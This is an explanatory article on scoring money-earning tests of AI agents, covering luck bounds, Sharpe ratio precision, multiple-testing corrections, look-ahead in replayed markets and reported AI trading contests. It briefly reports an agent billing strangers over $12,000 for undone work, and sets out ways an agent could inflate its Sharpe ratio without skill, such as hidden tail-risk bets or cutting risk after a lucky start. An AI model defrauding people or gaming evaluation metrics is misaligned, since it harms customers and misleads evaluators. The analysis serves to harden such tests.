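# Risk-adjusted and repeated-trial designs for money-earning tests of AI agents

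## What is a money-earning test, and what can luck alone achieve in it?

A money-earning test gives an AI agent some money, real or simulated, and scores it on how much it has at the end. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it browse the web, send email, write code and make payments without a person directing each step. Such tests are appealing because profit is hard to dispute. Most benchmarks grade answers to prewritten questions, whereas a shop's bank balance depends on whether customers buy anything. But the balance also depends on luck, and the result of a single attempt does not show how much.

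Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed the best-known money-earning test. Alan Turing's test of 1950 had a human judge hold a text conversation and guess whether the other party was a machine. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Suleyman argued that language models had nearly passed it, and that a new test should measure what an AI can do in the world. The agent would have to follow the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from "just a $100,000 investment". Suleyman expected this to involve designing products, dealing with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiating contracts and running marketing campaigns. A human could still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. He thought something like this might be as little as two years away.

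In January 2026 Suleyman shortened the test. Agarwal (2026) reported the new version on January 6 in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, and Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* reproduces the post: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" This version adds the word "legally" and drops the retail platform and the deadline. On a literal reading, an agent could now pass with one lucky evening at a licensed casino. Suleyman surely did not mean that. A month later he told the Financial Times that he expected models to pass during 2026, and he was still describing an AI that invents a product, builds a business and markets it, according to a summary of the interview in Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026). But whoever runs the test has to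 score a number, and a casino win can produce the same number as a successful business.

The *stake* is the money the agent starts with, which is $100,000 in Suleyman's test. The *multiple* is final wealth divided by the stake, so Suleyman's target is 10x. A *run* is one attempt, from the stake to the final balance. An agent has an *edge* if its bets or deals have a positive expected profit after costs. *Ruin* means losing the whole stake or going bankrupt under the test's rules.

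### What an agent with no edge can do

A no-edge agent has no skill and makes only fair bets, meaning bets with an expected profit of zero. It is useful because its chances are easy to calculate.

If a thousand such agents start with $100,000 each, they hold $100 million in total. Fair bets neither add nor remove money on average, so the group's expected total at the end is still $100 million, whatever strategies the agents use. Each agent that finishes with $1 million accounts for $1 million of that total. On average, then, at most a hundred agents can reach $1 million, and the average can be that high only if all the others finish with nothing.

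The general argument takes a few lines. Write S for the stake and W for final wealth. Since every bet is fair, the expected value of W equals S. Since the agent cannot fall into debt, W is never negative. The outcomes in which W reaches m times the stake therefore contribute at least mS × P(W ≥ mS) to the expected value, and all the other outcomes contribute at least zero. So S ≥ mS × P(W ≥ mS), and dividing through by mS gives

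P(W ≥ mS) ≤ 1/m.

By Markov's inequality, a gambler who has no edge and can't lose more than the starting stake has at most a one in two chance of doubling it, a one in ten chance of multiplying it by 10, and a one in a hundred chance of multiplying it by 100.

The no-edge agent can reach the ceiling. One fair bet of the whole stake at nine to one turns $100,000 into $1 million with probability one in ten. An agent that keeps making fair bets until it holds either $1 million or nothing also succeeds one time in ten, whatever the sequence of bets. Quitting while ahead doesn't help either, because 1/m also limits the chance that the agent's wealth *ever* reaches m times the stake during the run. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this stronger inequality in 1939. Real casinos are only a little worse than fair. On a European roulette wheel, a bet on three numbers returns twelve times the money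 with probability 3/37, so $100,000 becomes $1.2 million about 8.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a fair bet at the same multiple.

The no-edge agent cannot reach 10x cautiously. Suppose it holds a portfolio with no expected gain that fluctuates about as much as a stock index, say 20% a year. Over three months, the standard deviation of the logarithm of its wealth is about 0.1, while the logarithm of ten is 2.3, so the target is some 23 standard deviations away. A no-edge agent that makes 10x in a few months has almost certainly gambled most of its stake at some point. Its transaction record will usually show this, but a score based on the final balance ignores that record.

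The calculation assumes fair bets, no borrowing beyond the stake, and no general rise in the market. The first assumption causes little trouble, because fees, spreads and the casino's cut push the expected profit below zero, which lowers the agent's chance further.

Borrowing matters more. If the agent can end the run owing up to D dollars, the ceiling rises from 1/m to (S + D)/(mS + D). With a credit line of $100,000 on top of Suleyman's stake, luck can deliver the million 18% of the time, and with $900,000 of credit the figure is 53%. Few tests hand out loans on that scale, but many let the agent consume things it does not pay for, which also means that it is working with more than the stake. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and the directive to "make as much money as possible". Over 72 hours they spent about $360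 on real transactions and about $2,800 on inference, the computing cost of running the models. That is roughly $400 of inference per agent, more than the stake itself. Bottleneck Labs counted it as part of the loss; a test that left it out would flatter any agent that did turn a profit. (None did. Revenue was zero.)

The oldest complaint about the test is that an agent can pass it without skill in a rising market. Hackaday (2023) remarked that an Excel script choosing mutual funds could do the same, given enough time. That is true, but at 7% a year, money takes 34 years to grow tenfold. The 2023 instruction rules out the script by requiring the result "in a few months", but the 2026 wording does not. Over shorter runs, a rising market makes a modest difference, which can be measured against a *passive benchmark*, meaning what the stake would have earned with no skill or work, for example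 in an index fund. If the benchmark grows by a factor g during the run, and the agent's bets are fair relative to the benchmark, the chance of multiplying the stake by m through luck alone is at most g/m. A 20% rise therefore lifts the maximum chance of 10x from 10% to 12%. An agent that borrows to buy more of a rising market can exceed this limit, also without skill.

The calculation does not cover fraud. One of the Bottleneck Labs agents billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. If they had paid, the multiple would have been about 40x.

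### Ten times the money as evidence

The statistician Glenn Shafer has a theory that fits the problem of judging one 10x run almost exactly. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) treats a claim about probabilities as an offer to sell bets at the prices those probabilities imply. If a doubter buys some of these bets and multiplies the money at risk, that is evidence against the claim. The factor by which the money is multiplied, which Shafer calls the betting score, measures how strong the evidence is. In a money-earning test, the claim being tested is "this agent has no edge", and the betting score is the agent's final money divided by its starting money.

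A conventional significance test can be read as an all-or-nothing bet. The test rejects a hypothesis if an event occurs that would have only a small probability α, often 5%, under that hypothesis. A $1 bet on that event at fair odds returns 1/α dollars if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Rejection at the 5% level thus corresponds to a 20x return, and a 10x return corresponds to rejection at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most scientific journals would accept. On a rough scale, Shafer suggests that a score of 5 "might merit attention" and treats scores of 100 or 1,000 as possibly conclusive. By that scale, reaching Suleyman's 10x target would be a good reason to repeat the test.

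Shafer does not think that scores and p-values convert one for one. A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The statistician computes it after seeing the result, whereas a bettor has to commit beforehand. Shafer penalizes the p-value for this hindsight by converting it to a score of 1/√p − 1. A p-value of 0.05 earns a score of only 3.5, and a score of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, which sounds far more impressive than 10%. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, replied that this formula has no apparent justification and called it "most unnatural". Greenland prefers the negative natural logarithm of p, which matches a score of 10 to a p-value of about 0.00005. Shafer concedes that any such rule is arbitrary. For money-earning tests it seems safest to stay with the 10%, since the agent picks its own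 bets, and an agent that picks one long shot will succeed one time in ten.

A second result of Shafer's explains why two identical multiples can deserve different treatment. Every betting score is also a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the outcome was under a rival hypothesis than under the one being tested, and the choice of bet determines the rival. For a single all-or-nothing bet, the rival is that the bet was certain to win. A 10x at roulette therefore favors "the agent knew where the ball would land" over "the agent has no edge" by ten to one, but hardly anyone will find the first hypothesis plausible beforehand. An observer who gave it one chance in a hundred before the bet should give it about 9% afterward. If the same 10x came from several hundred modest deals, the rival hypothesis would be that the agent had a small advantage in each, which people do believe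 about competent merchants.

Shafer's accounting also deals with selective reporting. He imagines a scientist who tests twenty factors at the 5% level, betting a dollar on each, and wins $20 on the last one. She has bet $20 in total, so her score may be no better than 1. Similarly, if an operator funds ten runs of Suleyman's test and publicizes the one that reached $1 million, but the other nine lost everything, the operator has only recovered the $1 million staked across all ten.

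### The repairs, and where they come from

Designers have several ways to make a lucky gamble count for less. They can adjust profit for risk, usually with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of that excess return. They can set a drawdown limit, failing any agent whose wealth falls too far below its highest point. They can apply John Kelly's 1956 rule, either by having the agent bet the share of its wealth that maximizes long-run growth or by scoring it on the logarithm of the ratio of its final to starting wealth, so that losing everything scores negative infinity. They can also repeat the run and report the median result, which a single jackpot barely changes.

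All of these are familiar from trading and gambling, and it matters whether the test is a *trading test* or a *business test*. In a trading test, the agent trades things that already have a price, such as shares, cryptocurrencies or bets on football matches. Someone can value its holdings at any moment, it may make hundreds of similar decisions in one run, and the market price is a reasonable first guess at a fair one. The no-edge agent is a realistic comparison in this kind of test. In a business test, the agent has to make or find something and persuade people to buy it. Suleyman's test is a business test. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) lists its steps as coming up with an original product idea, writing an e-commerce plan, finding manufacturers and listing the item.

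Risk-adjusted and repeated-trial designs are hard to apply to tests in which an agent runs a business. A half-built web shop has no market price, so it has no daily returns from which to compute a Sharpe ratio. Kelly's rule needs odds as its main input, and nobody quotes odds on a new product. A business normally spends money before it earns any, so even a healthy one loses cash at the start, and a strict drawdown limit would fail it for buying inventory. Repeating a test with real customers is also slow and costs much more than repeating it in a simulation.

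An unskilled agent's best strategy also depends on the type of test. Its best hope of a high multiple in a trading test is to gamble, but in a business test with real customers, its best hope of a good *rank* may be to do nothing. No agent has so far come near 10x with real customers, although multiples have been higher with simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending-machine business with a stake of $500, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, or 31x. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results were published in December 2026, three models each started five real businesses with a stake of $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without making a sale, with an average loss of $89, or a multiple of 0.91x. An agent that had left all five stakes in the bank would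 have beaten it by $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 came second, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). It made 11 of the 12 sales and took $697.91 in revenue, but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the remaining sale and lost $256 per business. Andon Labs said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", but according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, that conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

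## What does a Sharpe ratio show, and how long a record does it need?

The Sharpe ratio measures how much return an investor earned per unit of risk. The economist William Sharpe proposed it in 1966 to compare mutual funds. In 1994 he restated it in the form most people now use, which is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of the excess returns. The excess return is usually the return above what US Treasury bills paid in the same period.

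Suppose an agent trades for a year and earns monthly excess returns of 3, −1, 2, 4, −2, 1, 0, 3, −3, 2, 4 and −1 percent. The average is 1.0% and the standard deviation is 2.37%, so the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.42. Investors normally quote annual ratios. Over twelve months the expected return grows twelvefold, while the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √12, or about 3.46, because good and bad months partly cancel out. The annual Sharpe ratio is therefore about 1.46, which most fund managers would consider good.

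Monthly returns cancel in this way only if they are unrelated. Lo (2002) showed in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that multiplying by √12 is correct only in special cases and can overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous month's, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, the right multiplier is about 2.6, which lowers the agent's annual ratio from 1.46 to 1.10.

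Benchmarks such as *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) report the Sortino ratio next to the Sharpe ratio. The Sortino ratio divides by the downside deviation, which measures only shortfalls, so large gains do not count as risk. For the same twelve months, it is 3.1.

An agent that doubles all its bets doubles both its average return and its standard deviation, so its Sharpe ratio stays the same. This is what makes the ratio attractive for money-earning tests. A no-edge agent has a true ratio of zero however much it bets. (An agent that keeps its whole stake in Treasury bills has no ratio at all, since it comes to zero divided by zero. A test scored this way needs a separate rule for agents that do nothing.)

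The Sharpe ratio removes the effect of a single jackpot's size, but it can still make a lucky gambler look like an excellent trader. As in the previous section's lucky gamble, suppose an agent leaves its stake in Treasury bills for three months, except for one evening of roulette that multiplies it by 10. Its record has N days, one with an excess return of J and the rest with zero. The average is J/N and the standard deviation is J/√N, so the daily ratio is 1/√N. J cancels out, so a win of 2x or 100x would produce the same ratio. The annual ratio is 1/√T, where T is the length of the record in years, which gives 2.0 for three months.

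### The standard error

A ratio computed from a record is only an estimate of the agent's true ratio. Lo worked out how far off it is likely to be. For n independent, normally distributed returns,

standard error ≈ √((1 + SR²/2) / n),

where SR is the ratio per period. With daily or monthly data SR² is small, so the standard error is close to 1/√n. For the annual ratio, it is close to **1/√T**. A one-year record has a standard error of about 1, and a three-month record has a standard error of about 2. The roulette player's ratio of 2.0 is thus one standard error above zero, and it would be one standard error above zero for any size of win and any length of record.

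The Sharpe ratio of the agent with twelve monthly returns is also imprecise. It is 1.46 with a standard error of 1.04, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.5. Even ten years of data leave a wide range. R/Finance's *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the US stock market's Sharpe ratio from 2011 to 2020.

An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs a four-year record before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. At four years, it still has only a 50% chance of reaching that threshold, because half of all estimates fall below the true value. It needs about eight years for an 80% chance.

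| True annual Sharpe ratio | Record needed for an even chance | Record needed for a four in five chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 2 weeks | 1 month |

Measuring more often does not help much. Minute-by-minute prices give a better estimate of the standard deviation, but the average return over a period depends only on the starting and ending balances. Making more independent bets helps more. An agent with a 10% edge on even-money bets of a fixed size has a ratio of about 0.1 per bet and needs about 400 bets to reach two standard errors, whether these take a season or a weekend. A short trading test can therefore identify an agent that has a small edge on each of many independent bets, but not a good long-term investor.

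### Alpha Arena

The best-known trading test of AI models lasted 17 days, so an annual Sharpe ratio calculated from it has a standard error of about 4.6. A model's ratio would have had to exceed 9 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

The startup Nof1 ran this test, season 1 of Alpha Arena, from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies on the exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts let a trader bet with borrowed money on a price rising or falling. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, then carried out the model's orders. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model's only goal was to maximize profit. Each prompt also included the model's current Sharpe ratio "to help normalize for risky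 behavior", but the models were not instructed to maximize it.

Accounts of the final balances differ. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* lists each model's profit or loss, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reproduces balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared.

| Model | Final balance from Protos' figures | Final balance in ForkLog |
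|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

Nof1 published its own account while the contest was still running, so it does not settle which figures are right. ForkLog noted that the contest's website showed worse results than Azhang's list. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, which agrees with Protos. The Protos figures are probably more accurate. In both versions, Qwen won, DeepSeek about broke even and the other four lost heavily.

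Qwen's 22% gain depended heavily on when the contest ended. Protos reported that both Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money as of October 27. A week later, DeepSeek's gain had shrunk to 5% and Qwen had lost about two fifths of its account. If an account fluctuates by 10% a day, which seems a modest guess for these two, the standard deviation of its return over 17 days is about 41%, so a 22% gain is only about half a standard deviation.

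The Sharpe ratio that the models saw can't have restrained them much. Nof1 reproduces two snapshots of Claude's account. The first shows a balance of $10,259 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.018. Less than sixteen hours later, the balance was $12,296, Claude held positions worth more than seven times that amount, and the ratio was 0.026. These look like ratios per call, not per year. If so, the standard error at the second snapshot was between 0.024 and 0.030, and the ratio was about one standard error above zero. By the end, Claude had lost 31% of its stake.

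Fees, on the other hand, can be measured without statistics. In 17 days, Qwen paid $1,654 and Gemini $1,331, or 17% and 13% of their stakes. During development, fees had consumed the models' quick small gains, so Nof1 introduced leverage and encouraged fewer, larger positions. This cut trading costs but left fewer independent bets, so the result depended more on luck. Nof1 did not expect any of the models to do well, warned that early successes might be luck, and listed the small sample and short period among the season's flaws.

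Nof1 ran a follow-up, season 1.5, from November 20 to December 3, 2025, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. Eight models traded US technology stocks in four parallel contests, again with $10,000 per model in each contest. The combined portfolio lost about a third of its capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profits, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor carried in May 2026. Under one prompt, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20 made 158. Nof1 was then preparing a second full season, in which models could search the web and think for longer.

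*Prediction Arena* (2026) had a similar outcome on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on real events, where six models traded $10,000 each for 34 days from January 12. All six lost money, between 4.4% and 26.8%. The best model won 51.9% of its settled positions and the worst won 15.4%. Without the prices paid, this gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill, because a contract that costs 15 cents and pays a dollar should win about 15% of the time.

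### The best of many tries

The blogger Jim Moran tracked 11 arenas for Flat Circle, ThinkAdvisor reports. Every arena had at least one model that made money, but the median model was profitable in only two. As with Shafer's twenty factors, the Sharpe ratio of a model picked because it won must clear a higher threshold than that of a model picked in advance.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado built that bar in two steps. In 2012 they defined the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which López de Prado (2017) writes as

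PSR = Φ( (SR − SR\*) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ).

Here SR is the measured ratio per period, SR\* is the ratio to beat, n is the number of periods, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability using the normal distribution. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when the worst losses are larger than the best gains, and kurtosis, γ₄, is high when extreme returns are common. For normal returns they are 0 and 3, and the formula reduces to Lo's. If the agent with twelve monthly returns has normal returns and SR\* is zero, its PSR is 91%, meaning that an agent with a true ratio of zero would do worse than this 91% of the time. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the PSR is only 82% for the same ratio. The adjustment for shape matters because an agent can raise its ratio by taking on the risk of rare, large losses. TraderMath's *Deflated and Probabilistic Sharpe Ratios*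 describes that shape as typical of strategies that sell insurance.

The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, from 2014, is the same formula with a particular choice of SR\*. Instead of zero, the bar is the ratio that the best of N strategies would be expected to reach if none of them had any skill. It is approximately

SR\* ≈ s × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718N))],

where s is the standard deviation of the ratios across the N tries, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For one-year records s is about 1 when nobody has skill. The bar is then 1.6 for ten tries, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.3 for a thousand. If the agent with a ratio of 1.46 was the best of ten, it did slightly worse than the best of ten no-edge agents would on average, and its score falls from 91% to 46%. In a 17-day contest with six entrants, the bar is a ratio of about 6.

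These numbers assume that the tries are independent. A model given ten different prompts will tend to buy the same stocks each time, so the effective number of tries is smaller than ten. In practice, the bigger difficulty is finding out N. SharpeBench, a benchmark from June 2026, uses the deflated Sharpe ratio to score AI agents, but no formula can correct for prompts that a developer tried and did not report.

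Researchers seldom make this correction. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 influential papers and found no deflated Sharpe ratio in any of them. For example, the trading system FinMem has an adjustable risk setting, and its developers chose the value that earned the highest return in the test itself. They also repeated their trials five times, but Xu and colleagues point out that repetition doesn't correct for how the setting was chosen.

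### Why an index fund can score well

An agent with no skill can have a high Sharpe ratio, even over a long record from a single attempt. Stocks have on average returned more than Treasury bills, and the usual explanation is that investors want to be paid for bearing the risk. Anyone who holds an index fund earns this extra return. The US market's estimated Sharpe ratio from 2011 to 2020 was about 1, so an agent that bought the index on the first day and held it would have looked like a capable fund manager. A Sharpe ratio above zero shows that taking the risk paid off, but evaluators need to compare the agent with the passive benchmark to tell whether it contributed anything.

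The simplest remedy is to subtract the benchmark's return in place of the Treasury bill rate, which Sharpe's 1994 definition allows. But this flatters cautious agents in a falling market. An agent that keeps half its money in cash will lose about half as much as the index and appear to have beaten it. A regression handles this better. It splits the agent's excess return into the part that moves with the market and a constant remainder:

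excess return = alpha + beta × market's excess return + noise.

Beta measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the remaining return, which is attributed to skill. Researchers often add terms for well-known investing styles, such as favoring small companies or stocks that have recently done well, because anyone can follow those cheaply too.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this to 91 runs of six models. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks, and made decisions after every fifth trading day. The runs replayed three markets: the rally from January to November 2026, when an S&P 500 fund gained 12.1%; the bear market of 2022, when it lost 18.6%; and the crash and rebound of 2020, when it finished up 17.2%. The regression's four factors were the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum.

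No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, the four factors made up 78% of the components of the return. On average, all six models lost less than the index in 2022 because they held less stock, with 44% of their money in shares on an average day. On a leaderboard, those smaller losses would look like skill. Holding less stock hurt their returns in 2020, when they had 69% in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A simple trend-following rule beat every model's average in both the 2020 and 2026 markets.

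A single run is weak evidence, because its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent that really beat the market by 5 points a year would usually fail the test. Wang's Sharpe ratios were just as imprecise. For the leaderboard entries, the median 95% interval was 3.9 units wide, almost exactly what Lo's formula predicts for one year. The average alpha over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any positive alpha shared by these models is probably very small. However, the models ranged only from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, and the strongest models might do better.

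Wang also got more information out of a single year by scoring trading decisions instead of account balances. The runs contained 9,101 purchases and sales. For each one, Wang swapped the stock for a random one from the same sector, kept the day and the direction, and repeated this a thousand times. An agent with no skill should land at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents landed at the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. The random trades take place in the same market on the same day, so a general rise in prices helps them and the agent equally.

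### Replayed markets

Wang could test 2020 and 2022 only by replaying them, and in a replay the agent may use information that did not exist at the time, a problem called look-ahead. Careless dating of the news is one cause. Many replays match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. appears next to the 4 p.m. closing price. Wang tried a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when each headline was available only after its actual publication and trades were made at the next morning's opening price.

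The other route is the model's memory. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with what happened. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Wang therefore ran each period twice, once with real names and once with the companies, dates and price levels disguised. Disguise makes recall harder, but a model may still recognize a crash as deep as March 2020's.

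It is hard to get a long enough record without look-ahead. A live test rules out look-ahead but, by the table above, it would have to run for years. A replay can cover years in an afternoon, but they are mostly years covered by the model's training data. *AlphaForgeBench* tested strategies written by six models on prices from 2021 to 2025, which brings the standard error down to about 0.45, but that period may overlap with the models' training data. A four-year record on data a model has never seen can't exist until the model is four years old, when few people will still be using it.

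Most trading tests in the literature have short records and may also have look-ahead. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers from a collection of research on trading with language models. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions and five hypotheses before coding began. Language models coded the papers, and a script checked that every judgment rested on a real quotation. Of the 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test. The median test period was 12 months, and a quarter of the tests lasted six months or less. In 51 papers the test period overlapped, or may have overlapped, with the model's training data, and 50 of these did not control for it.

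Of the 75 papers, 40% reported how many strategies they had tried or gave an adjusted result, whereas Zhang had predicted that fewer than 10% would report the number. But 13 of the 23 papers that gave only a count were counting repeats of a single setup, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is calculated from the number of different setups. Excluding those leaves 17 papers, seven of which made a correction. Among the 13 papers that stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. The best of about thirty strategies with no skill would be expected to reach 2.0 over one year.

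Half of the trading tests deducted no costs, and only seven of the 75 modeled costs from market data. Zhang expected papers that ignored costs to report higher Sharpe ratios, and their median was higher, at 3.46 against 1.62. But only two of the papers that ignored costs stated a ratio, so Zhang rightly declines to treat the gap as evidence. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of the trading system TradingAgents that gives a cleaner comparison. Over one year and five stocks, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

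## How can an agent raise its Sharpe ratio without skill?

An agent can raise its Sharpe ratio without skill by taking a small risk of a very large loss, by changing how much risk it takes based on its results so far, or by smoothing the returns it reports. Economists first described these methods for human fund managers. Returns below are excess returns unless stated otherwise.

### Hidden rare losses

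Suppose an agent makes one bet a month that gains 1.01% with a probability of 99% and loses everything with a probability of 1%. The bet is fair, since 0.99 × 1.0101 = 1, so the agent has no edge. It has a 0.99¹², or 89%, chance of avoiding the loss for a year, and its record then shows a gain of 12.8% with no volatility. By the 1/m rule, an agent with no edge has at most an 89% chance of multiplying its stake by 1.128, so this strategy reaches the maximum.

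The agent's Sharpe ratio is infinite, which might make an evaluator suspicious. The agent can avoid this by adding unrelated fair bets that give its returns a standard deviation of 1% a month. Its annual Sharpe ratio is then about 3.5, and its probabilistic Sharpe ratio is 99.7%. The probabilistic ratio's correction for skewness doesn't help, because the monthly returns in the record aren't skewed. An evaluator would have to watch for 69 months to have an even chance of seeing the loss.

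The same bet works faster in a short contest. An agent that made it every day for 17 days, the length of Alpha Arena's first season, would have an 84% chance of finishing 18.6% ahead, enough for second place that season.

Bets that usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot are easy to find. On a prediction exchange, the agent can buy contracts for 99 cents that have a 99% chance of paying a dollar. It can also bet on coin tosses, staking 1/127 of its money and doubling the bet after each loss until it wins. It gains 0.79% unless it loses seven tosses in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance of happening and would lose it all its money.

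Professional investors usually raise their Sharpe ratio without skill by selling options. A *put* option gives its buyer the right to sell a share or an index at a fixed price. Someone who sells a put with a fixed price far below today's is insuring the buyer against a crash. In most months the seller keeps the premium, which is the price the buyer paid for the option, and pays nothing out. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) points out that a manager who sells one such option and keeps everything else in riskless assets has some chance of an infinite Sharpe ratio, which makes the *expected* ratio infinite.

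*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) recounts a Wall Street Journal story about Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. Its strategy seems to have included selling puts on US stock indices. Its manager reportedly promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

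Goetzmann and colleagues also calculated how far options can raise the ratio when the record is long enough to include the crashes. They assumed an index with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, and Treasury bills paying 5%. Measured on yearly returns, the index's Sharpe ratio is 0.631. An investor who holds the index and sells 0.84 calls per share, at a strike price about 1% above the starting level, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling puts as well raises it to 0.743, and no combination of options can raise it above 0.748. These strategies don't require a forecast. The investor gives up the largest gains, which count as risk in the ratio, and when selling puts also accepts deeper losses in a crash.

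With monthly returns, the largest possible improvement is only 1.4%, so selling options hardly improves an agent's true ratio in a test of a few weeks. But it can inflate the measured ratio, which leaves out any crash that didn't happen during the test.

The Sharpe ratio's penalty for large gains is itself a flaw. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who knew which firms in each industry would do better over the coming year. Buying those firms and betting against the others would have earned an average of 64% a year from 1981 to 1999, with no losing year. This strategy's Sharpe ratio is 4.26, not far above the 3.5 of the no-edge agent with a little noise. The agent with twelve monthly returns in the previous section had a ratio of 1.46. If it had earned 20% instead of 4% in one of its two 4% months, its ratio would have fallen to 1.35.

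### Changing the risk midway

An agent can also raise its Sharpe ratio by adjusting its risk to suit its results so far. Suppose an agent with no edge, whose returns usually vary by 3% a month, happens to make 4%, 2% and 3% in its first three months. If it puts everything in Treasury bills for the other nine months, it ends the year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.83. If it keeps betting as before, it can expect about 0.9, because the later bets add volatility but no profit on average.

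Stopping early also preserves statistical significance. After the agent stops trading, its Sharpe ratio falls as the flat months accumulate, but the standard error falls at almost the same rate. If an agent with no edge checks its daily record at ten evenly spaced points in the year, and stops the first time it is 1.96 standard errors ahead, it will reach that lead about 10% of the time. An agent that can't stop early will finish that far ahead only 2.5% of the time.

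Goetzmann and colleagues derived the best policy for an investor who wants the highest ratio over the whole period. If the average return so far is x and the ratio so far is H, and the investor can hold a portfolio with a ratio of F from now on, the average return to aim for is

target = x × (1 + 1/H²) / (1 + 1/F²).

The formula applies when x is positive. After a loss, the investor should borrow as much as possible, so that the later returns swamp the earlier ones. One of their examples has 40% of the period gone, a past volatility of 15% and a future ratio of 0.6, which an index fund might provide. Their formulas then give these results:

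| Average return so far | Average return to aim for | Expected ratio for the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | as high as borrowing allows | 0.43 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 6% | 12% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 8.6% | 0.63 |
| 14% | 8.0% | 0.73 |

A bad start does surprisingly little harm, because the investor can still expect a ratio of 0.43, however large the early loss was. Since a good start is worth protecting, it is attractive to begin with a gamble. For an agent with no edge, F and the target are both zero, which is why the lucky agent above should switch to Treasury bills. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) likewise finds that maximizing the ratio means taking more risk after bad results and less after good ones. It also finds that a manager who does this over a short horizon harms clients who invest for longer.

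It is less clear whether human managers do this. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks, in which mutual fund managers took more risk after a poor first half of the year, but Busse disputed the finding using daily data. Hedge fund managers seemed to increase their risk when behind other funds, but not when behind a fixed benchmark. Some of this risk-taking may be an attempt to climb the rankings, unrelated to Sharpe ratios.

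### Smoothing the reported returns

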